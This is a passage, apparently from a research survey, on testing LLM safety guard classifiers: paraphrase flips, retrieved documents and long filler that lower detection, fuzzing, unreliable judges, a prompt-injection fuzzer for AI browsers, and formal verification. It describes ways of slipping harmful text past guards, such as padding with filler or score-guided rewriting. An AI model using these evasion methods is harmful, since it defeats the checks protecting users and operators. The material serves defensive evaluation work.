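| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

(Some figures don't agree with the study's detailed results. After training, the three bins for Llama Guard 3 8B average 27.8%, not 24.7%, and those for Granite Guardian 8B average 5.3%, not 9.1%.)

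ShieldGemma 2B ended with the lowest flip rate and was still wrong about more than half of the BeaverTails replies.

The average is a poor measure because it counts the three bins equally, although one may hold a hundred times as many replies as another. Before training, Llama Guard 3 8B's average flip rate was 44.5%, but its rate over all replies was probably below 2%. The average can also fall when no label changes. Pinneri and Louizos show this with temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident models that divides the log-odds by a constant. Dividing by 5 turns a score of 0.9 into 0.61 but can't move any score across 0.5, so every label stays the same. Yet after scaling, ShieldGemma 9B's average flip rate fell from 29.8% to 1.1%, a larger drop than training achieved, because many safe replies had moved into the ambiguous bin and lowered the share of flips there.

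Splitting the replies at 0.5 avoids this problem, and the results are less encouraging. The flip rate fell for all six guards among replies they labelled unsafe, but it rose for five of them among replies they labelled safe, for example from 1.3% to 2.9% for Llama Guard 3 1B.

Since the safe group is much larger, the total number of flips may have gone up. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the flip rate among replies labelled unsafe fell from 79.5% to 36.8%. The simplest fractions that match these rates are 31/39 and 32/87. If those are the actual counts, the number of flips hardly changed, and the rate fell because the guard labelled more replies unsafe. If it labelled about 1,500 other replies safe, flips in that group rose from about 19 to 44. The study's plots do show the scores of paraphrases moving closer together, but close scores can still fall on both sides of the threshold.

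A general shift towards "unsafe" could also explain some of the gain in accuracy, because lowering every score can improve accuracy if the guard was too lenient to begin with. Pinneri and Louizos argue that the gain shows a change in what the guards had learned, since temperature scaling can't improve accuracy, but this doesn't rule out a shift. One of their examples is a reply claiming that women avoid computer science because it is hard. Llama Guard 3 8B gave this reply and its paraphrase 0.94 and 0.90 before training, and 0.44 and 0.40 after. The new label is probably better, but the two scores were already consistent, so the improvement has nothing to do with paraphrase. Comparing the trained guard with the original at a stricter threshold would show how much of the gain came from the shift.

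### Styles the guards had not seen

A guard might learn the patterns of one paraphraser instead of learning to ignore wording. Pinneri and Louizos tested for this with four styles absent from the training data: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk. They conclude that the gains generalise, but this is clear only for the confidently unsafe bin.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe, before | After | Confidently safe, before | After |
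|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.3% | 37.0% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.9% | 27.3% | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20.0% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27.3% | 16.7% | 49.4% | 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3% | 18.2% | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.6% | 25.0% | 11.5% | 10.2% |

In the confidently safe bin, the rate rose for three guards and fell for three. Granite Guardian 8B also flipped slightly more often in the ambiguous bin, at 72.0% compared with 68.9%. Training can move replies between bins here too, so these changes don't cleanly measure its effect.

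Before training, the rates in the safe bin were between 6% and 49% for restyled replies, compared with under 1% for ordinary paraphrases. Unusual style therefore affected the guards far more than plain rewording did, unless the restyled replies had also changed in meaning.

### One model as writer and judge

Some of the paraphrases had changed the meaning. In one example, a Shakespearean paraphrase turned a statement that people with mental disabilities should be kept apart from society into a question about whether they should be. Llama Guard 3 8B's score rose from 0.26 to 0.94. That is surely too high for such a question, but asking whether to do something isn't the same as recommending it.

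The main threat to the study is that Qwen 1.5 4B both wrote the paraphrases and approved them. A model that misses a distinction when it rewrites a sentence is likely to miss it again when it checks the result. A model trained to be polite may also soften hateful replies as it rewords them. Softening would produce many flips from unsafe to safe and few in the other direction, which matches the results.

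The judge's precision was about 64% at its ordinary setting. The figure of over 90% that Pinneri and Louizos give holds only for its most confident verdicts. At a confidence cut-off of 0.95, their example of a stricter filter, precision was 83% and the judge found 14.5% of the matching pairs.

The 64% is probably too low for this use, because only about a quarter of the sentence pairs in that check matched, whereas most deliberate paraphrases presumably do. The judge accepted 57% of matching pairs and 10% of the others. If 80% of Qwen's paraphrases were good and the judge accepted good and bad ones at those same rates, about 96% of the accepted paraphrases would be good. The true figure may be lower, since bad paraphrases are harder to spot than unrelated sentences. Even with a 4% error rate, about a third of replies with ten paraphrases each would have at least one bad paraphrase, which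 is enough to flip a reply.

A study that checked its paraphrases more carefully found much smaller effects. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested typing errors and five kinds of English rewording, one of them written by a person, on users' requests to AI agents. Two language models from different companies checked that each version asked for the same task, and a person read them all. After subtracting the flips caused by a change in spacing, none of the general-purpose guards changed more than 1.4% of its verdicts. ShieldAgent, a guard trained to judge agents, changed 3.5%. These guards judged a tool call that stayed the same, so rewording the request should have affected them less than rewording a reply affects a guard that judges the reply. The study also counted individual verdicts rather than sets with at least one flip.

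Results are easier to interpret when the original prompts are known to be harmless. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi paraphrased 150 harmless prompts from two collections designed to provoke false alarms. Five guards, including Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service, blocked between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases at their default thresholds. These false positive rates include prompts that a guard would have blocked in any wording. Punjabi then used paraphrases to set a separate threshold for each prompt, which brought the false positive rate down to 11–23% but also reduced the share of real attacks that the guards detected from 36–100% to 10–42%.

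## Harmless retrieved documents tested on five guard models

A guard can also change its verdict when a question's wording stays the same and only the text around it grows. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. The documents help the main model answer with facts it never learned or can't reliably reproduce.

A guard that checks the whole prompt also reads the retrieved documents. She and colleagues tested the relation that adding harmless documents should not change the guard's label. They used Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. The gpt-oss models are general-purpose, so the team gave them Llama Guard's instructions to make them act as guards.

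### The input and output tests

The input test used 6,795 harmful queries from seven published benchmarks. Nearly half came from AART, a collection generated with the help of AI. For each query, a keyword search retrieved the five best-matching passages from 27.9 million in English Wikipedia, and a template combined them with the query. Each guard classified the query alone and then the combined prompt.

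For the output test, eight language models produced 54,179 replies to the combined prompts. Each guard judged every reply twice, once with the question alone and once with the question and its documents.

Input labels flipped in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from about 3% for gpt-oss-120B to 24% for Llama Guard 4, the newest Llama Guard. Output labels flipped in 8.4% of cases, ranging from 5% to 15%.

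The guards ranked differently on inputs and outputs. gpt-oss-20B was the second steadiest guard on inputs and the least steady on outputs. Llama Guard 4 was the worst on inputs but the steadiest of the three Llama Guards on outputs. Steadiness on outputs also depended on which model wrote the replies. Replies from Google's Gemma 7B caused the fewest flips in Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most in gpt-oss-20B. A developer who has tested a guard only on prompts, or only on another model's replies, therefore knows little about how steady it will be on a given model's replies.

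### Negative and positive flips

The flip rate compares two labels from the same guard, so nobody has to know the right answer. That is how She and colleagues could use 54,179 unlabelled replies. But the flip rate can't distinguish damage from correction. Let n be the share of items with negative flips (right to wrong) and p the share with positive flips. Then

flip rate = n + p,

change in error rate = n − p.

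If n and p are both 5%, the flip rate is 10% and the error rate hasn't moved.

The term "negative flip" comes from work on model updates. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used it in *Positive-Congruent Training* for images that an old classifier labelled correctly and its replacement gets wrong. A new version can make fewer errors overall and still fail on cases that the old one got right.

Every query in the input test is harmful, so the right label is known. On average, 72% of the flips were negative, meaning that the guard blocked the query on its own but let it through with documents, and the false negative rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. These figures don't quite fit together. A total flip rate of 10.9% and a 7.3-point rise imply that 9.1% of the queries flipped negative and 1.8% flipped the other way, which would make 83% of the flips negative. The 72% is probably an average that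 weights the five guards equally, although Llama Guard 4 produced far more flips than the others. At a rate of 9.1%, an average guard let through about 620 queries with documents that it had blocked without them. The benchmarks' own scores could not have revealed these bypasses, because the benchmarks contain only the bare queries.

The replies had no labels, so She and colleagues checked a sample of flips by hand.

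| Guard | Negative flips among 30 (harmful queries) | Negative flips among 10 (harmless queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 17 | 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 24 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 22 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 23 | 3 |

For harmful queries, 96 of the 150 flips (64%) were regressions. Llama Guard 3 was the exception, with the documents correcting 20 of its 30 sampled verdicts. If 64% of all the output flips were regressions, the documents would have reduced accuracy by 8.4 × (0.64 − 0.36), or about 2.4 percentage points, which is much less than the 8.4% flip rate.

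### One document or ten

She et al. also varied the number of documents from one to ten. One document was enough to cause most of the flips. When checking outputs, gpt-oss-20B flipped 12.4% of its labels with one document and 15.5% with eight. The other guards' output flip rates rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points with more documents. When checking inputs, only Llama Guard 4's flip rate changed noticeably with the number of documents. Replacing the keyword search with Contriever, a search model that matches by meaning, lowered the input flip rates of all five guards, but many flips remained.

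The template's instructions are another possible explanation for the one-document result. The template includes instructions for the model to answer the question from its own knowledge and the documents, so a one-document prompt adds both these instructions and a document to the bare question. The study doesn't test the template without documents, which would show how many flips the instructions cause by themselves.

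Much longer additions reduce detection far more. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful and harmless texts in Wikipedia filler, after removing every passage that any of several guards had flagged. They tested 15 guards. This count includes two Qwen models twice, because each has a strict and a loose setting. When the total length increased from 256 words to about 32,000, the share of harmful texts that the guards caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while the share of harmless texts they passed fell by only 1.3. Llama Guard 3's detection rate fell from 66% to 15%, and Llama Guard 4's from 56% to 7%. The rate for the most robust guard, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, fell from 84% to 69%.

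To test whether length alone lowered the share caught, Chen and colleagues also filled the same space with copies of the harmful text. The share then fell by 18 points, compared with 51 with filler, so most of the loss with filler comes from dilution.

Dilution should also have affected the retrieval study as the number of documents grew, but it had little effect, and the reason isn't obvious. Length can't fully explain this, because Llama Guard 3 had already dropped from 66% to 38% at about 1,000 words of filler. The layout may matter more. The retrieval template puts the question last and labels it as the question, whereas *LongGuard* inserts the harmful text at various positions without a label, and guards missed it most often when it was in the middle.

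### Harmless questions

The same documents made guards more lenient with harmless questions. In a test of 1,569 such questions from two collections designed to provoke false alarms, adding the documents flipped about 14% of the input labels. On average, only 33% of those flips changed a correct label to a false alarm, so the documents removed more false alarms than they created.

Together with the results on harmful queries, this looks as if the documents push guards towards "safe" in general, much as raising the score at which a guard blocks would. She and her colleagues suggest that guards may associate encyclopaedic prose with safe content, or may default to "safe" when a prompt becomes complicated.

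A different experiment gives some support to the first. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked language models to judge records of agents' behaviour against a written policy, then added irrelevant version numbers and committee notes to the policy. This changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. So irrelevant text doesn't always make a model lenient, and its style may matter. The comparison is loose, though, because they added the text to the policy rather than to the records being judged.

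A push towards "safe" can't explain every flip, because it would never make a guard block a harmless question it had previously passed, and that happened to roughly one question in twenty. Ordinary questions would presumably flip less often, since these were designed to sit close to the line between safe and unsafe.

### When documents should change the label

The relation assumes that the documents are irrelevant to the verdict, but search results are sometimes relevant. "How do I kill a child process?" is a routine programming question, and a guard that blocks it alone but passes it alongside a few passages about operating systems has used the context correctly. The guards' instructions also listed misinformation as an unsafe category, and an encyclopaedia article can properly change a verdict on whether a reply is false. Other replies, such as "The second method is the most reliable",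 may be harmless or dangerous depending on what the documents describe.

Context matters even more for guards that judge agents' actions. *SameFact* (2026) contains 300 pairs of cases that share the same tool call and differ in only one background fact, such as whether a record authorises the action. One case in each pair is safe and the other is unsafe, so a guard that ignored context would get one of them wrong.

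Random documents avoid most of this difficulty, since a passage about a medieval bishop shouldn't affect a guard's verdict on a question about explosives. She et al. drew five random Wikipedia passages for each query and repeated the draw five times. Output flip rates were 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points lower than with relevant documents for four of the five guards. Most of the flips remained, so useful information in the documents can't be the main cause. On inputs, random documents caused fewer flips than relevant ones in Llama Guard 3 and both gpt-oss models, but more in Llama Guard 4 and slightly more in Llama Guard 2.

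She and colleagues conclude that relevant documents tend to be more disruptive. Chen and colleagues found the reverse for harmful texts placed in long filler. Of the 15 guards, 14 caught more of these texts when the filler was on a related topic, though the average difference was under five points. The studies measure different things, because a flipped verdict can be a correction, and only *LongGuard* screened its passages. Relevance probably has a small effect, whose direction depends on the guard and the set-up.

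*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan, 2026) has a cleaner design with four conditions: no documents, a document that contains the answer to the harmful request, related documents without the answer, and random safe documents. It tests main models rather than guards. Even harmless documents led to unsafe answers in some of the five models tested, so retrieval may weaken a system's guard and its main model at the same time.

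### Flips that would have happened anyway

She et al. ran the guards at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word. They don't report running a guard twice on the same prompt, so some of the flips may still be random variation.

Even at temperature 0, a model can give different verdicts on the same prompt. When Weng and colleagues reran identical prompts, between 0.7% and 6.8% of verdict pairs differed, depending on the model. GPT-5.4-mini, which had the highest rate, also changed 7–9% of its verdicts when they reworded the policy without altering its meaning. Nearly all of those changes were noise, but without the reruns it would have looked like the model most sensitive to wording.

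Those models ran as commercial services. Noise may be lower, and easier to remove, when testers run open models themselves. One source of noise is batching, in which a server processes several requests together, which slightly changes the arithmetic. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how often batching changed whether a model refused a request. The rates ranged from 0% to 2.39% across 15 models. In a follow-up on 55 unstable cases, 22 flipped again under standard software, and none flipped under a version whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch.

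These were main models, and the gpt-oss guards could be noisier. gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts under Demirkiran and Ernstberger's placebo. Its noise must have been lower in the input test here, because documents and noise together flipped only about 3% of its labels.

Without reruns to measure noise, the direction of the flips can partly serve the same purpose. If two runs differ only by chance, negative flips (right to wrong) should be as common as positive flips (wrong to right). In the input test, positive flips affected about 1.8% of queries. Noise could therefore explain about 1.8 points in each direction, or roughly 3.6 of the 10.9 points, but it can't explain the rise in missed queries.

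The output result is less certain. Of the hand-checked flips for harmful queries, 36% were positive, so if noise causes positive and negative flips equally often, it could account for up to 72% of the flips. The 64% that were negative is still clearly more than half (the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 71%), so the documents did some damage. But subtracting the flips that occur in a plain rerun might reduce the 8.4% flip rate considerably.

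Reruns would also show which individual flips happen again, which a developer should check before trying to repair them. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that a language model comparing the answers of two closely matched chatbots changed its outcome on 21.2% of prompts in an identical rerun, while the overall score stayed stable.

### Attempted remedies

She and her colleagues tried two general remedies. Letting gpt-oss-120B reason for longer reduced its flip rate by about 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. They couldn't report a result for gpt-oss-20B because it used up its token allowance before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases.

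The other remedy was to tell the guards to ignore any retrieved documents. This lowered the flip rate for three of the five input guards and all five output guards, but it raised the share of negative flips for four of the input guards. When that share rises, a lower flip rate can bring very little benefit. For example, if flips fall from 100 to 80 while the negative share rises from 70% to 85%, negative flips fall only from 70 to 68, while corrections fall from 30 to 12.

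For long inputs, Chen and colleagues cut the text into blocks and flagged the whole text if the guard flagged any block. With blocks of 256 words, the average F1 score of six guards rose from 40% to 78% on the longest texts. The score fell by one point on the shortest texts, and checking every block takes more computing. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) proposes redesigning the guard itself to separate the text being judged from the context used to interpret it.

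An application's developer may not need any of these for the input check. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* explains that an application can send the user's question to the guardrail before it retrieves anything. The documents then can't change the guard's verdict. A company that hosts a model can't do this when it receives prompts its customers have already assembled. The documents also need a separate check, since not every collection is as harmless as Wikipedia.

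## Templates, grammars and fuzzing for guardrail inputs

Tests that alter existing prompts can cover only the topics and situations in the original collection. Testers can also build inputs from parts, using either a template, which is a sentence with blanks to fill, or a grammar, which also varies the structure of the text. A feedback-guided fuzzer uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones.

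### Templates with slots

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models. One of its templates is "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". If a tester supplies 5 negations, 10 verbs and 20 things, the tool combines them into 1,000 sentences, such as "I didn't love the food". A sentiment classifier should label all of them negative. CheckList also includes invariance tests and directional tests, which both check metamorphic relations.

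The templates exposed faults that ordinary test scores did not show. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained to classify film reviews. On held-out reviews containing a negation, the models were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate. But when the negation came at the end of a template sentence, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT got 84.8% wrong and RoBERTa 7.2%. When neutral words separated the negation from the praise, the failure rates were 74.0% and 30.2%. BERT did much worse than RoBERTa on both tests, although their accuracy on the held-out reviews was similar. Commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed at least 90% of the cases in each test.

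It isn't clear how much of CheckList's success came from the templates. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Six had no guidance, six had a list of language skills to test (such as handling negation or the order of events), and six had both the list and the template tool.

| Group | Tests per person | Cases per test | Serious bugs per person |
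|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of skills | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

The list more than doubled the number of bugs found. Adding templates multiplied the cases per test by about 40, but people found only slightly more bugs, and with six people in each group the difference could be due to chance. Deciding what to test seems to have mattered more than generating many examples of it. Similarly, Microsoft's own team had already tested its sentiment service extensively, but in a five-hour session it thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it hadn't known about.

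### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied the approach to hate-speech classifiers in *HateCheck*. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, and chose 29 kinds of statement to test. Eighteen are hateful and eleven are harmless but resemble the hateful ones. One harmless test replaces "I hate" with "I love" before the name of a group.

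The team generated 3,495 cases from 460 templates and wrote another 406 individually. Five annotators labelled each case. The team removed the very few they disagreed about, along with others from the same templates, which left 3,728. It used these to test two versions of BERT, trained on different collections of tweets, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja.

| System | Hateful cases correct | Harmless cases correct | All cases correct |
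|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first collection | 75.5% | 36.0% | 63.2% |
| BERT, second collection | 65.5% | 48.5% | 60.2% |
| Perspective | 89.5% | 48.2% | 76.6% |
| SiftNinja | 9.0% | 86.6% | 33.2% |

A classifier that called everything hateful would have scored 68.8% on HateCheck, more than either version of BERT. Ordinary testing had already shown that the BERT models were mediocre, with F1 scores of about 70% on held-out tweets, with the hateful and non-hateful classes weighted equally. HateCheck showed where systems failed. Perspective correctly passed 98% of harmless swearing, but only 3.8% of statements such as "No Muslim deserves to die" and 16–18% of replies condemning hate speech. It apparently reacted to hateful phrases regardless of the words around them.

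Many templates have a slot for one of seven groups, which gives 421 cases per group and 2,947 in total. Perspective's accuracy was between 79.6% and 80.8% for every group, so changing the group probably seldom changed its verdict, and testing all 2,947 cases showed little more about it than testing 421 would have. Varying the group was much more informative for the first BERT model, which got 35% of the cases about women right and 69–74% of those about each of the other six groups.

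Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. HateCheck also tests each kind of hateful expression separately, so no case combines a slur with swearing, for example. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten languages, with 27 kinds of test in each except Mandarin, which has 25. It dropped tests of reclaimed slurs and of slurs with an innocent second meaning, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent, and adapted the spelling tests to Arabic and Chinese writing. Language experts wrote the new cases by hand, and *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the total as 36,582.

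### A small grammar

A grammar can put parts in different orders and place one inside another. The following rules produce short messages to an office assistant, each with a sender, a quoted passage and a request. The arrow means "consists of" and the vertical bar means "or".

- message → sender, passage, request | sender, request, passage
- sender → "From a customer." | "From a colleague." | "From the library."
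- passage → heading, text
- heading → "Quote:" | "Forwarded:"
- text → "The parcel is late." | "The office is closed." | "The book is due." | "The meeting is on Monday."
- request → opening, task
- opening → "Please" | "Kindly"
- task → "translate it." | "summarise it." | "answer it."

One possible message is "From a customer. Forwarded: The parcel is late. Please translate it." The grammar yields 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 288 messages. If a passage may also consist of a heading and another passage, quotations can contain quotations and the number of messages becomes infinite. A limit of two layers gives 864 messages, and a limit of three gives 2,016.

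To test a guard, a tester would replace some of the texts with harmful ones, such as a scam letter. The right label may depend on the task, since translating a scam for its victim is harmless but rewriting it to be more convincing is not. If only the text and the task matter, a person can label all 288 messages by judging 12 pairs of text and task. This could give wrong labels if the sender also matters, for example if a security team has asked for a sample scam to use in training.

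Rule coverage, one measure of how thoroughly tests use a grammar, is the share of the grammar's options that appear in at least one test. Four of the 288 messages are enough for full rule coverage, because no slot has more than four options. But a guard might fail only when a forwarded passage comes after the request, and four messages could easily miss that combination. Twelve well-chosen messages cover all 105 pairs of options from different slots.

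Covering more combinations of grammar elements helped find faults in hardware simulators, which predict how a chip design will behave. *GI-RTL-Fuzz* (2026) directed GPT-4 towards rarely used parts of the design language's grammar. Coverage of three-element combinations rose from 35% to 52%, and the number of disagreements between simulators rose from 23 to 41. Several disagreements may share one cause, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean 18 more bugs.

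A tester who draws messages at random also needs to know how often each kind appears. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that can produce any whole number but returns 0 half the time and almost never exceeds 30. The nested quotations have the same problem. If the generator adds each further layer with probability 1/2, only about one message in a million has more than 20 layers. Ng and colleagues built a library, Basalt, that lets developers prove facts about these probabilities before running any tests.

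A message can follow the grammar and still not make sense. The small grammar can produce a message that asks the assistant to answer "The office is closed", which few people would send. A grammar for a programming language similarly allows a rule to compare a number with a name, so Cedar's test generators also keep track of types. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) tested programs that process structured text and database queries. Three methods that combined a grammar with a language model reached more of the programs' code than a generator that used only the grammar. Language models can also write the generator. According to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, such generators found substantially more distinct crashes than changing a few hand-picked inputs did, and took much less work than writing a grammar by hand.

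### Holding out branches

If a developer trains a guard on a random half of the 288 messages and tests it on the rest, every sender, heading, text and task in the test will also have appeared in training. A high score then shows only that the guard can handle new combinations of familiar parts. A harder test leaves a whole branch out of training, for example by training on the 144 messages headed "Quote:" and testing on the 144 headed "Forwarded:".

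In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT on HateCheck repeatedly, each time leaving out one of the 29 kinds of test, one of the seven targeted groups or one of the 11 classes of related tests. Training improved accuracy on the kinds of test and the groups left out, but accuracy on the classes left out fell slightly, though the fall was not statistically significant. The difference is probably because closely related tests were still in the training data when a single kind of test was left out. Developers who hold out too narrow a set of tests will overestimate how well a fix generalises. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) also leaves out whole test types, such as all the invariance tests.

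Training on HateCheck also made BERT worse at classifying ordinary tweets. In one tweet, somebody asked for a scholarship and put a space after every letter. BERT gave the correct label, "not hateful", a probability of 98% before the training and 1% afterwards. HateCheck's five spelling tests, including one that adds spaces between letters, contain only hateful cases. The model had therefore probably learned that odd spacing means hate, which a control set would have revealed.

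### Feedback-guided fuzzing

*NeuronFuzz* (2026) describes the usual parts of a feedback-guided fuzzer. The fuzzer starts with seed inputs, a scheduler picks one, and a mutator changes it. The fuzzer then runs the program on the changed input and uses the feedback to decide how often to mutate that input again. When the target is a language model, the mutator is often another language model that rephrases, lengthens or shortens the text. A judge, which may be a classifier, a set of rules or a language model, decides whether the target has failed.

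A guardrail returns a label, so the judge only has to decide whether the changed input is still harmful.

Fuzzers for ordinary programs usually rely on code coverage, favouring inputs that run code no earlier input reached, because that code may contain undiscovered bugs. Coverage works for policy engines and rule-based filters, but it is of little use for a guard model, which performs much the same calculations whatever the text.

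One substitute is neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose activity exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested neuron coverage and more elaborate versions of it on five language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise, so high coverage mostly showed that the inputs were new. Coverage did usually rise with the variety of the tests. Using it to guide the search took extra computing and produced only slightly more inputs that fooled the models, by 4.56% according to the abstract or 3.35% according to the introduction.

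Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, measure only activity related to safety. They run a small set of harmful prompts through the model and find the main directions in which its internal activity varies. If v is one of these directions, h(x) is the activity for prompt x and μ is the average activity for the set, the score for that direction is

v · (h(x) − μ).

Coverage depends on how widely a collection of tests activates these directions, separately and in combination. Wei and colleagues report that this coverage rises with effective and varied attacks but not with harmless or repetitive prompts, whereas neuron coverage fails to screen those prompts out. But the directions come from prompts the tester has already collected, so a kind of harm missing from that set may not have a direction.

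Outside testers can't see a guard's internal activity, but they can use its outputs. The most direct signal is a change in score. Suppose a guard blocks at 0.5 and a harmful prompt scores 0.97. Three successive changes bring the score down to 0.90, 0.72 and 0.48. A fixed test would only record the first two as passes, while the fuzzer keeps them and builds on them. A service that returns only a label doesn't reveal this gradual change.

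The fuzzer can also favour inputs that differ from those it already has, so that it doesn't spend all its time on variations of one flaw. A third option is to favour inputs on which two guards disagree, as in differential testing.

### Unreliable judges

The easiest way to lower a guard's score is to make the text less harmful, and a fuzzer will do this unless the judge rejects the harmless variants. The more variants the judge has to check, the more likely it is to make a mistake. Suppose a guard is perfect and the judge wrongly calls 1% of harmless texts harmful. If a fuzzer produces 100 harmless variants of a prompt and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false bypass is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 500 variants it is over 99%. A fuzzer that keeps its successes as new seeds makes this worse, because it produces more texts that the judge misclassifies in the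 same way.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from language models under attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. People labelled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals, so the result doesn't describe judges' accuracy in general. But fuzzing also selects answers that a judge has flagged, so the sample is a reasonable guide to judges' errors there.

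The study corrects an attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest corrected rate. That attack can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to be wrong. Using several judges doesn't reliably fix this, since on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. Collecting several apparent successes for each request worked better than stopping at the first.

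### A fuzzer for AI browsers

Some tests can avoid judging language by checking only what an assistant does. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* (Cohen, 2025) describes a fuzzer for browsers with an AI assistant that can read pages and click links. The fuzzer tests whether text on a web page can make the assistant do something its user didn't ask for. It generates a page, opens it in a new tab, activates the assistant and checks for one forbidden action, such as clicking a planted link. It then sends the result to a language model to generate a new version of the page.

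A click is a much clearer signal than a judge's opinion, and Cohen reports no false positives. But Cohen acknowledges that the test produces false negatives, because an assistant that gives its user a misleading summary without clicking anything passes.

The fuzzer has 248 starting templates and picks each with a probability proportional to w·e^(αs), where w is a fixed weight, s is the template's past success rate and α is 2. This mildly favors templates that have worked before. With equal weights, a template that has worked 15% of the time is about 35% more likely to be picked than one that has never worked.

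The design is useful, but the paper contains no measured failure rates for real browsers. Cohen's abstract reports as a finding that AI browsers and extensions failed in 58–74% of cases by the tenth round. However, the table with these figures labels them "projected" and the model behind them "illustrative", and doesn't name the products. Cohen's formula for the failure rate after i rounds, 1 − e^(−0.23i), gives 50% after three rounds, whereas the table lists 0–8% for the same products.

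Another table compares language models as generators, which succeeded in 5, 8 and 15 of 100 attempts. Cohen calls these "example data", and the target was a simplified assistant built for the purpose. The claim that a stronger generator succeeds 3.3 times sooner comes from the same demonstration. None of these figures can show how well commercial browsers resist attack or how much feedback improves a search.

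### Fixed tests and adaptive search

A developer can run a fixed set of generated tests on two versions of a guard and compare the results. But a grammar, like the nested-word generator for the deletion filter, covers only what its author thought to include. The office grammar produces no messages with two requests, so a guard could mishandle every such message and still pass all 288 tests. Ribeiro and colleagues list worst-case security problems among the things CheckList can't test directly.

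Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, trained a guard on grammar-generated cases and cut bypasses on held-out families from 75% to about 1%. A search guided by the guard's score still got past it on 47 of 50 items. The 1% is an average over attempts fixed in advance, while the search needed only one success among many attempts on each item. The average is more relevant to operators whose users rarely try to evade the guard, and the search result to those who expect determined attackers. When a search finds a new kind of failure, the developer can add it to the grammar as a rule, generate many variations and run them on every later version of the guard.

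## Mathematical proofs about a guard classifier

A search that finds no way past a guard may have missed one, because it tries only some of the possible inputs. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to prove that three guard classifiers block everything in a region built from known harmful prompts. The proofs failed for all three, and the guards also missed some of the known prompts.

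### Why the usual proof doesn't suit text

Researchers first developed such proofs for image classifiers. An image is a list of pixel values, and changing every value slightly leaves the picture looking the same. The images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε form a box with one dimension per pixel. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives every image in the box the same label.

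Text has no such box, because the words in a sentence can't each change by a tiny amount. A language model converts a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a tester can draw a box around that instead. But most points in the box match no sentence, and many sentences with the same meaning lie outside it. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured the problem with small classifiers for medical queries and for questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. They drew a box around the embedding of each such message in the training data, then counted how many boxes a verifier could prove and how many altered versions of the messages fell inside any box.

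| Distance from centre to side | Robot questions: boxes proved | Altered versions inside | Medical queries: boxes proved | Altered versions inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |

The small boxes were easy to verify but nearly empty. The embeddings had 30 dimensions, so a box ten times as wide in every dimension has 10³⁰ times the volume, but the verifier succeeded on hardly any of these larger boxes.

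A box can also contain sentences that should get a different label. When a language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", it wrote "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the listener is human. If both sentences fell in one box, a successful proof would guarantee the wrong label for the second.

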